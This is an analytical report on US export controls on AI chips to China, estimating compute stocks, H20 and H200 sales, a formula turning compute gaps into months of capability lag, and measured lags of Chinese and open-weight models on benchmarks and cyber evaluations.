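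At the end of 2025, the American stock of computing power was about 7.1 times China's. Another million H200s would lower that ratio to about 4.8 if China received them and raise it to 7.6 if American companies did. If nobody received them, it would stay at 7.1. Sending them to China changes the ratio more because a million chips would increase China's stock by half and the American stock by only 7 percent.

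Nvidia cannot always redirect chips so easily. In the quarter after the US stopped H20 sales to China in April 2025, Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion. It sold about $650 million worth to unrestricted customers outside China, who could buy better chips, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. A control announced in advance would have given Nvidia time to use the same factory capacity for something else. Redirected chips may also go to a data centre that rents to Chinese companies, and so return to China's side as rented compute.

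### What the H20 restrictions cost China

Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on H20s between the chip's introduction in 2024 and April 2025, when sales stopped. These purchases gave them about 45,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, so each quarter without H20s left China with roughly that much less computing power.

Smugglers supplied a similar amount. The *Financial Times* reported that more than $1 billion of restricted AI chips reached China between April and July, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents. Some of those chips would have arrived anyway, so they did not fully replace the H20s. But the figures suggest the halt in H20 sales reduced China's total compute only modestly in those months, while making it more expensive.

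The US government began issuing licences again in July. Nvidia reported no H20 sales to China for the quarter that ended that month (Fortune, 2025). H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. At the earlier average price of $12,000, that is about 4,000 chips, or 600 H100-equivalents. By then Beijing had itself restricted H20 imports, so American rules did not cause most of the H20 shortfall in China's total for late 2025.

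The Council on Foreign Relations concluded in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The United States then offered a chip with six times the processing power, and Beijing's response makes that conclusion less convincing.

### From permission to delivery of the H200

President Trump's administration announced in December 2025 that it would allow H200 sales to China, subject to a 25 percent tariff that the government would collect when the chips passed through the US for testing.

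Two months after the announcement, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, an official told Congress, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-May the United States had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but none had shipped, according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company did not know whether China would let any in, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China*.

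Beijing wanted to limit its dependence on American technology without leaving its developers short of chips. Tang and Tran cite reports that it approved some imports only if the buyer also purchased Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio. In July, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training. For inference, the officials wanted companies to use Chinese chips first.

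Several large internet companies did receive H200s, about 10,000 each by early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), which also reported that another 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) gives Nvidia's licensed sales to China as $2.4 billion for the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was no longer shipping these chips to China, but did not explain why.

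The sales and storage figures are hard to reconcile. At about $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for 96,000 H200s, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded many of the chips in Hong Kong as sales to customers elsewhere, or may not have recorded them as sales yet. The two anonymous sources for the number in storage may also be wrong. If "several" companies means at least three, between 30,000 and 100,000 H200s had probably reached mainland China by November.

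An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so readers can compare each limit on sales directly with the 2.0 million H100-equivalents China owned at the start of the year.

| | Number of H200s | Addition to China's owned stock |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario for 2026 from the Council on Foreign Relations | 3 million | 150 percent |
| Possible under the US volume limit, in an estimate cited by Tang and Tran | just under 1 million | just under 50 percent |
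| Ten licensed buyers at the limit of 75,000 each reported by King | 750,000 | 37 percent |
| In storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne | 600,000 | 30 percent |
| Total that Beijing might approve, as reported in July | under 200,000 | under 10 percent |
| Probably in mainland China by November | 30,000 to 100,000 | 1.5 to 5 percent |

### Comparing the forecasts with the outcome

The Council on Foreign Relations calculated what would happen if Nvidia exported three million H200s to China, as a scenario and not a forecast. It found that China would gain more compute in 2026 than it could make itself in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. The arithmetic is sound, but the scenario came before BIS published its volume limit and did not allow for Beijing blocking most of the chips. Actual deliveries were at most about a thirtieth of the three million assumed.

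Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 2026, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legal imports to provide about 60 percent. His forecast covers smuggled and domestic chips as well, but not rented ones. A B300 has about 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so his central figure is roughly 800,000 H100-equivalents, of which 480,000 would be legal imports. (The ratio of 3.5 under the American rules is higher because those rules give credit for the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic.)

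If 100,000 H200s arrived and the rest of his forecast was right, China would have acquired about 420,000 H100-equivalents, near the bottom of his range. Its owned stock would have grown by about 20 percent in 2026, after more than doubling in 2025. Stronger production by Huawei or more smuggling could raise that figure considerably. But worldwide sales of AI compute have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the gap in owned chips almost certainly widened again.

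An estimate of a future relaxation's effect should therefore start with the lowest of three numbers: what Washington permits, what Beijing permits and what the seller can supply. In 2026 the American limit on H200s was well above the Chinese one, so tightening it somewhat would not have reduced the number China received. The American restriction on the newer Blackwell chips did have an effect. In late October, a server with Blackwell chips was on offer in China for more than 20 million yuan, compared with about 6 million for one with eight H200s. The H200 price had tripled in a year, so Chinese companies wanted more chips than Beijing was letting in.

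The next step is to subtract the chips that buyers would have obtained another way. Tang and Tran expect that Chinese companies would rent less if they could buy more H200s, because owning chips can be cheaper and less exposed to policy changes. Smuggling might also fall, as Epoch AI thinks it did when the United States allowed H20 sales to China again. If 200,000 legal H200s replaced 50,000 smuggled chips and 50,000 rented ones, China would gain only 100,000 chips' worth of usable compute.

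The effect of a relaxation also depends on whether it allows one shipment or a continuing supply. In the example of the two growing stocks, suppose the smaller side receives one extra unit at the start, doubling its stock, and afterwards buys only what it would have bought anyway. The gap immediately falls from 4 to 2, but after two years it has risen to 7.2, compared with 9 without the shipment. To keep the gap down, the extra supply would have to grow along with the larger side's purchases.

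The H200s in Hong Kong could still add to China's computing power if Beijing changes its mind, even though Nvidia has stopped shipping more. Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the US rules, may prove just as important. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. If each card had only the processing power of an H20, three million would add 450,000 H100-equivalents, several times what China gained from the H200 by November.

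## Converting a compute gap into months of delay

A developer with a tenth of its rival's compute can usually build what the rival has built, but later. The compute needed for a given capability falls every year as methods improve, and the developer keeps adding chips. The size of the gap and the speed of these two changes give a rough estimate of the delay.

### The formula

Suppose the leader reaches a new capability today, with a model that takes all the compute it can spare. Three numbers matter:

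- *R*, the compute gap between leader and follower on that day
- *a*, the factor by which the compute needed for the capability falls each year
- *g*, the factor by which the follower's compute grows each year

Today the follower has only 1/*R* of what it needs. After *t* years its compute has grown by a factor of *g*<sup>*t*</sup> and the requirement has fallen by a factor of *a*<sup>*t*</sup>, so it reaches the capability when (*a* × *g*)<sup>*t*</sup> = *R*. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

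lag in years = ln *R* ÷ (ln *a* + ln *g*)

Lin and Heim's RAND commentary cites a halving every eight months, which makes *a* about 2.83. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and doubles it every year, the lag is 2.30 ÷ (1.04 + 0.69) = 1.33 years, or about 16 months. With a fourfold gap and the same growth, the lag is about 10 months. With a tenfold gap and no growth in the follower's compute, it is about 27 months.

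Because the formula uses the logarithm of the gap, every doubling of the gap adds the same delay, 4.8 months on these figures. Going from 10 to 20 adds as much delay as going from 2 to 4.

If the compute gap stays tenfold, the follower reaches each new capability 16 months after the leader. If the gap grows, so does the lag. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If a leader kept up that rate while the follower only doubled its compute each year, a tenfold gap would become 20-fold after one year and 40-fold after two, and the lag would grow from 16 months to 21 and then 26.

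The lag is infinite, and the barrier absolute, only if the compute requirement always stays above what the follower can assemble. Even if the requirement never falls, a follower that doubled its compute every year would close a tenfold gap in 40 months.

The formula gives the whole lag, including the part that would exist without export controls. If the gap is 10 and would have been 4 without the controls, they account for about 6 of the 16 months. A control that also slows the follower's purchases lengthens the lag further. If the follower's compute grew by only 20 percent a year, roughly the growth estimated for China's owned chips in 2026, a gap of 10 would mean a lag of 23 months rather than 16.

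The right value of *R* depends on whether the comparison is between countries or companies. The national gap at the end of 2025 was about 7 to 1 in owned chips, or 5 to 1 including chips China rents. Gaps between companies can be wider. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). An *R* of 10 is therefore reasonable for comparing companies, and 5 to 7 for comparing countries if China pooled its chips.

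### How fast the requirement falls

The eight-month figure is a historical estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Anson Ho and colleagues studied 230 models and found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about 20,000-fold over nine years, or roughly threefold a year.

Several other estimates are close to that. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three with halving times of six to eight months, including a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. But the range had widened by August 2026, when *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cited estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

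The most recent attempt to weigh all the evidence is Ho's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026). He estimates the rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Unlike the 2024 figure, his estimate includes gains from post-training. The table repeats the calculations with his numbers.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed (*a*) | Gap of 4, follower doubles yearly | Gap of 10, follower doubles yearly | Gap of 10, follower adds no chips |
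|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 2.83-fold (halving every eight months) | 10 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
| 50-fold | 4 months | 6 months | 7 months |

Cutting off all the follower's new chips adds almost 11 months to its lag if efficiency improves at the older rate of 2.83, but less than 3 months at the newer rate of 10, because the follower then catches up mostly through better methods. Controls cause a shorter delay when efficiency improves quickly, though each month of delay then represents more progress.

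The estimates vary so much because the data are poor. An analyst needs to know when each model came out, how capable it was and how much compute went into it, but developers often keep the compute figure secret. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, which makes it difficult to compare models released far apart. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), on which Ho also worked, put many benchmarks on one scale to get around this. Its central estimates of the improvement were still 6, 10 or 20 times a year, depending on the method. Comparing just two models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply a 244-million-fold improvement per year.

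For a follower, the relevant rate is the yearly fall in the least compute anyone has needed to match an existing model. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), measures this directly. For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the lines gives a 60-fold fall each year, or a halving every two months, while the median is 16-fold. With a compute gap of 10 and a follower that doubles its compute yearly, these rates give lags of 6 and 8 months. Each line rests on only a handful of models, so the tenfold rate remains the safer central figure.

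### Why efficiency does not close the gap by itself

Better methods give followers access to old capabilities (the access effect), but they also help the leader (the performance effect), as Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown stress in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1, neither buys more, and methods become ten times more efficient over a year. The follower's 1 unit can then do what 10 units did a year earlier, so it matches the leader's old model. But the leader's 10 units now do the work of 100, so the follower is still 12 months behind.

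The GPT models followed this pattern, except that the leader also spent more. OpenAI paid at least $4.6 million for the compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price. By 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4, which reportedly cost up to $100 million. Heim and Huang similarly argue that the efficiency that let DeepSeek train V3 on about 2,000 H800s would have let it train a much stronger model on 200,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s. They think Americans should be glad that DeepSeek did not have those chips.

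The example assumes that both sides learn of every improvement at once. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the methods and data behind GPT-2 in 2019 and almost nothing about GPT-4 four years later. If secret methods make a leader's compute twice as productive, a tenfold gap in chips becomes a twentyfold gap in effective compute.

Efficiency gains close the capability gap only where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost nothing left to gain and everyone else caught up.

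### What makes the lag shorter

To catch up, a follower needs techniques that help it more than the leader, because those that improve everyone's compute efficiency equally leave the gap unchanged. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Ho examines how developers might use such techniques to make up for a tenfold compute shortage, and finds distillation the most promising.

A lagging developer that trains its model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation, benefits from the compute used to train the stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the stronger model's capabilities and needed 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation can also require little data. A developer can distil DeepSeek's R1 with about 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from its exchanges with Claude.

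How much compute distillation saves a follower depends on the capabilities it wants. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the distilled models needed several times less pretraining compute to reach a given score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and at least hundreds of times less on MATH, a mathematics test. Smaller models kept less of R1's ability. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8 percent, the 32-billion-parameter distilled version scored 72.6 percent, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9 percent. Ho tentatively guesses that, across a broad range of tasks, distillation reduces the compute needed severalfold but less than tenfold.

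If distillation cuts the follower's compute requirement to a third, the lag shortens by about 8 months at the older rate of efficiency improvement, or 4 at the newer. Analysts risk counting this benefit twice, because some of the highest estimates of *a* may already include part of it. Published figures for training compute usually leave out the teacher model's share, so distilled models make efficiency seem to improve faster than it does.

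Distillation cannot take a follower past its teacher model, and it cannot begin until the follower has access to that model. If the leader keeps its best model private for six months, distillation from it is delayed by six months. Reasoning models also learn by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and a follower still has to build and run that training itself.

Copying methods is slower, but leaders find it harder to prevent. Researchers change jobs and talk to each other, and competitors have a better idea where to look once they hear that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for its own training run.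 Leaders also copy followers, and Ho doubts that copying comes close to making up for a tenfold compute gap.

Leaders also have to split their compute between research and serving users. Anthropic's estimated spending in 2025 was about 60 percent on training models and 40 percent on serving them. If a leader split its compute this way and a follower with few customers put 90 percent into research, a tenfold gap in total compute would be a 6.7-fold gap in research compute. That would shorten the lag by about 3 months at the older rate and less than 2 months at the newer one.

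A follower can save compute by serving few users, but this advantage may reverse over several years because the follower gives up revenue that could buy chips. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to keep adding compute faster than the rest of the industry.

### What makes the lag longer

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, described a fourfold handicap, which Heim and Huang quote as an admission of a 4-to-1 disadvantage in compute. Liang said his side needed "twice the computing power to achieve the same results", and that a further twofold gap in data efficiency brought the total to four. He was describing how much a developer gets out of its chips, not how many it has. A fourfold gap in chips alone means a lag of 10 months at the older rate. A fourfold efficiency handicap combined with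 a tenfold gap in chips makes an effective gap of 40, which means a lag of 26 months (15 at the newer rate). Liang said this before DeepSeek released R1, and the handicap may have shrunk since.

Such a handicap can come from running fewer experiments. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Barnett found that about half of recent innovations needed very little hardware to develop, but a developer also has to find out which of its ideas work in large models. Ho adds that the best-known advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of compute.

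There is also strong evidence that more efficient training could offset a compute gap. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports matching the base version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute, at a cost of roughly $500,000. Magic pursued efficiency because it has fewer than 100,000 chips. A Chinese developer that did as well and kept the method secret could more than make up for a tenfold gap. However, this is one company's result in predicting text, and developers with more chips now know that such savings are possible.

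A shortage of chips also leaves a follower with less training data, since developers increasingly use models to generate it. Heim and Huang describe a feedback loop in which a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1 produces worked solutions that help train its successor. R1 also took a lot of compute for generating data and running experiments, none of which is included in the cost of the final run. A shortage of data may matter more than it once did. Ho suspects that better data, more than better algorithms, explains most of the recent efficiency gains, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data. A follower can get some of this data through distillation, so the handicap is greatest when leaders block it.

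Some improvements also work better at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a training run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations and increases it a thousandfold in a run of 10<sup>25</sup>. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested this by training transformers, the design behind today's language models, and the older networks they replaced. Transformers were 6.3 times as efficient as the older networks at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. On that trend, a developer with a tenth of a rival's compute gets about 38% of the rival's efficiency gain.

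If new methods behave the same way, a tenfold annual improvement for the leader might be only fourfold for the follower, and the lag at a gap of 10 would be about 13 months instead of 9. The experiments also suggest that most of the efficiency gains measured in the past came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. Developers got more out of both as they scaled up. Chinese developers adopted these changes long ago and cannot gain from them again, so the historical rate may overstate how fast the compute they need will fall. But the experiments used tiny models, and the conclusions about frontier models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude. The objection to the historical rate also applies less to MIRI's method, which tracks the compute needed for a fixed capability.

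AI systems that speed up AI research could lengthen the lag without any change in the number of chips, because the leader has better systems and can run more of them. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, though OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in spring 2026, up from 2 percent a year earlier. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, cites researchers' own estimates that AI makes them two to four times as productive, and urges caution about both figures.

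Suppose AI raised the leader's yearly efficiency gain from tenfold to twentyfold while the follower stayed at tenfold. Even if both sides bought chips at the same rate, the effective gap would double every year, and the lag would grow by almost 3 months each year. The real effect would be smaller, because the follower also has AI research assistants and leaks would spread some of the leader's gains.

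OpenAI's own data may show such an acceleration. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on the company's own code. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and since February 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a comment that more efficient use of compute seems to be a very large part of the acceleration in AI research.

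In *gw's Shortform*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and the change came with a model that OpenAI's president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep fall in loss is a single catch-up and would fade over the next few models, whereas a lasting increase in the speed of research would keep loss falling steeply. Either way, the data combine better methods with larger training runs, so they do not give a new value for *a*. Gains inside OpenAI also do not lower the requirement for a Chinese developer until it learns how OpenAI made them.

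### Whether diminishing returns close the gap

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that developers with little compute will nearly catch up even if the compute gap keeps growing, because each additional unit of compute improves a model less than the one before. Eventually the leader spends enormous sums on improvements too small to matter, while cheaper compute and better methods bring everyone else to almost the same level.

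Their calculation starts from a published scaling law, in which *C* is training compute in operations:

loss = 1070 × *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7

No amount of compute can reduce the loss below 1.7. The "meek" developer always spends $1,000 on each model, while the leader starts at $1,000 and increases its spending about 3.6-fold a year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold a year.

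With these numbers, the difference in loss grows for a little over three years, peaks at about 0.20, and shrinks to 0.09 by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. In year ten the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that restricting compute may not be enough to stop frontier capabilities from spreading everywhere.

The lag in months, however, does not shrink in this model. By the lag formula, with the same numbers, the meek developer needs another nine years to match the leader's year-ten model, because the compute gap has been growing all along. It falls further behind in time even as the difference in loss between its models and the leader's shrinks.

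The argument assumes that every developer gets the same improvements in hardware and methods, but export controls are meant to keep better hardware from some developers, and secrecy limits the spread of methods. If the meek developer got no better hardware, the difference in year ten would be 0.16 instead of 0.09, though it would still shrink afterwards. The argument also relies on a scaling law for models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure that it holds for models that learn by trial and error or from AI-generated data, which now matter a great deal at the frontier.

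Their evidence from real models is mixed. The best models within a fixed price range per token were quickly catching up with the best models overall. When they compared models by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap was constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

A year later, all three and two colleagues gave the best reply to their own argument in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). They show that whether the gap closes depends on how one measures capability. On any measure with an upper limit, such as a test marked out of 100, the gap must eventually vanish because both sides approach the limit. On a measure without a limit, the gap usually persists or grows. The exceptions are measures that improve extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

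Two models can look almost equal on one measure and far apart on another. Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 percent of the steps of a task and another in 0.1 percent. Their success rates on a single step are close, at 99 and 99.9 percent. But if one mistake ruins the task, the first model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps and the second a task of 693. The better model is therefore far more useful to someone who wants to hand over a week's work, though it offers little advantage to someone who checks the work after every step.

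Fogelson and colleagues conclude that restricting compute through export controls can sustain a lasting gap in tasks where better performance always matters, but can only cause a delay in tasks where a fixed level of performance is enough. Guiding a novice through the production of a dangerous pathogen may be a task of the second kind, since most of the harm becomes possible once a model crosses a threshold. For such a capability, the lag in months is the right measure of what a control achieves, and governments have that long to prepare defences. Long autonomous projects in software or research are closer to the first kind.

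Even a gap that will eventually close widens first, and Fogelson and colleagues warn that it may stay wide for a long time. A follower that is only slightly behind may also lose in direct competition. In algorithmic trading, for example, a firm with a slightly faster system can take opportunities before its rivals reach them.

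## Checking the estimate against Chinese models since 2022

Published model scores provide a test of the lag formula. The formula predicts that the best Chinese model will trail the best American one by 6 to 8 months if the compute gap is fivefold to sevenfold, Chinese developers double their compute each year, and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year. With the older estimate of efficiency gains, it predicts 11 to 13 months.

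### Measured lags

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from which Epoch AI calculated both averages, combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale. On this index, Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, by an average of four months since January 2026. Every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, while most of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

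The most recent figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model had first scored at least as high to when the open-weight model's parameters became public. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. No open-weight model had overtaken K3.1 Pro by 3 December, so its lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months.

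Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks models can complete to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. This means the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open one can.

Tests of hacking ability mostly show longer lags. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models in mid-2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short tasks, one of them, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, matched American models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it only matched a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 7 months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

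AISI also tested Kimi K3 with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32 percent on a benchmark in which a model must turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The top American models averaged 76 percent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026). The American models gained the highest level of control in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and K3 in none. In the simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models step 28.5. The two institutes called their results preliminary, partly because the way K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

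| Source | Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models on many benchmarks | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI and CAISI | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and the top American models on writing attacks | 32 percent against 76 percent |
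| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on length of task | 4.4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on many benchmarks | 3 months |

### Why the figures differ

Some published gaps are differences in score, which do not convert into months at a fixed rate because the frontier advances unevenly. Stanford University's figure, a difference of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, does not show how long it takes to close that gap. On Raschka's scale, K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leading American model in December and three months behind it. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 12 percent below and six months behind. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points in 2026 and compared it to the difference between GPT-5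 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, yet the average lag was four months.

The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows until a Chinese developer releases something better. Suppose China's best model is three months behind at release and its successor, equally far behind, comes out six months later. The lag then grows from three months to nine before falling back to three, and averages six. A lag measured at release, such as K3.1 Pro's 64 days, is normally shorter than the average over time.

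All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true lag is the public lag plus any extra time that American developers wait, compared with Chinese developers, before releasing a finished model. If American developers wait six months and Chinese developers wait two, a public lag of three months means a true lag of seven. Nobody publishes these waiting times, so if American companies began to hold their models back for longer, Chinese developers would seem to catch up without having become any faster.

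The choice of tasks also affects the measured gap. CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, released that August. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 6.5 points higher than V3.1, a difference equal to most of the average gap between open and closed models in 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against measuring every model with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made.

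A wide gap on one test can also close quickly. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) describes tests on three new simulated networks. K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, did about as well as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap in hacking ability had "broadly held" since its earlier estimate of 4 to 7 months. K3's poor results in July therefore did not indicate that Chinese models would stay far behind on such tasks for years.

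Finally, the scores are uncertain. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. The first American model above that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier. But Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3. At the bottom of that range, K2.6 would have been more than eight months behind, and at the top it would have been ahead of every American model then on sale. The uncertainty about the lag is smaller than this, because errors in the scale tend to shift both countries' scores in the same direction.

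### How large an effect to look for

The gap in owned chips was about 4 to 1 at the end of 2023, just after the corrected chip rule took effect, and about 7 to 1 two years later. That widening adds about two months to the lag under the lag formula at the newer rate of efficiency improvement, or about four months at the older rate. China might have narrowed the gap without the controls, so the full effect of the controls could be larger.

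An effect of two to four months is no larger than the differences between published measurements of the lag, so an analyst can't find it from a chart alone. The analyst also has to consider what else could cause a lag and when each cause would take effect.

### Other causes of the lag

Money is the most obvious one. Z.ai's spending on research compute would buy about 8,600 H100s, less than a twentieth of what OpenAI's would have bought in 2024. By August 2026 Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, according to Cloutier and colleagues. A start-up allowed to buy more chips can still buy only as many as it can afford. But some Chinese developers have plenty of money. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can spend billions of dollars on chips, and AI Frontiers also reports that DeepSeek's founder saw chips, not money, as the obstacle. The controls can also reduce revenue, because a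 company without enough chips to serve its users earns less.

A shortage of skilled researchers is a less likely explanation. Amazon has money and can buy any chip it likes, yet Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when Amazon published the model's parameters in December 2026. Moonshot, a much smaller company with restricted access to chips, had a lag almost four months shorter. Export controls cannot explain Amazon's lag, so lags of three or even six months can also have other causes.

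Beijing's limits on purchases also contribute to the chip shortage. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that in January 2026 the Chinese government told agents to block imports of Nvidia's H200 and told companies not to buy the chips unless necessary. Brookings attributes this stance to a loss of trust in American chip companies, which Chinese regulators no longer consider reliable business partners. If the controls destroyed that trust, some of the shortage caused by Beijing's limits is an indirect effect of American policy. An estimate of the controls' effect since 2022 should include that portion, but a forecast of what another relaxation would achieve should treat Beijing's limits as a separate obstacle.

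The newest cause is American companies' effort to stop distillation. In September 2026 Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If these were as long as the exchanges attributed to MiniMax, they would contain about 180 billion tokens, more than 40 times what a developer needs to distil R1. In July Moonshot had denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited its own changes to the architecture, according to a Taiwanese news report, *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Both companies could be partly right, since a developer can improve a model's architecture and also train it on another model's answers.

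### Separating the causes

Timing is the most useful evidence. Chinese start-ups have had less money than their American rivals throughout the period, which can explain a steady lag but not a sudden slip. A finished chip takes one to two years to affect a model, so the H200s that Beijing turned away in early 2026 could hardly have contributed to a model before 2027, and their absence cannot explain a delay in 2026. Safeguards against distillation and the loss of rented chips can both slow a developer within weeks, so they are the most likely causes of any slip in late 2026.

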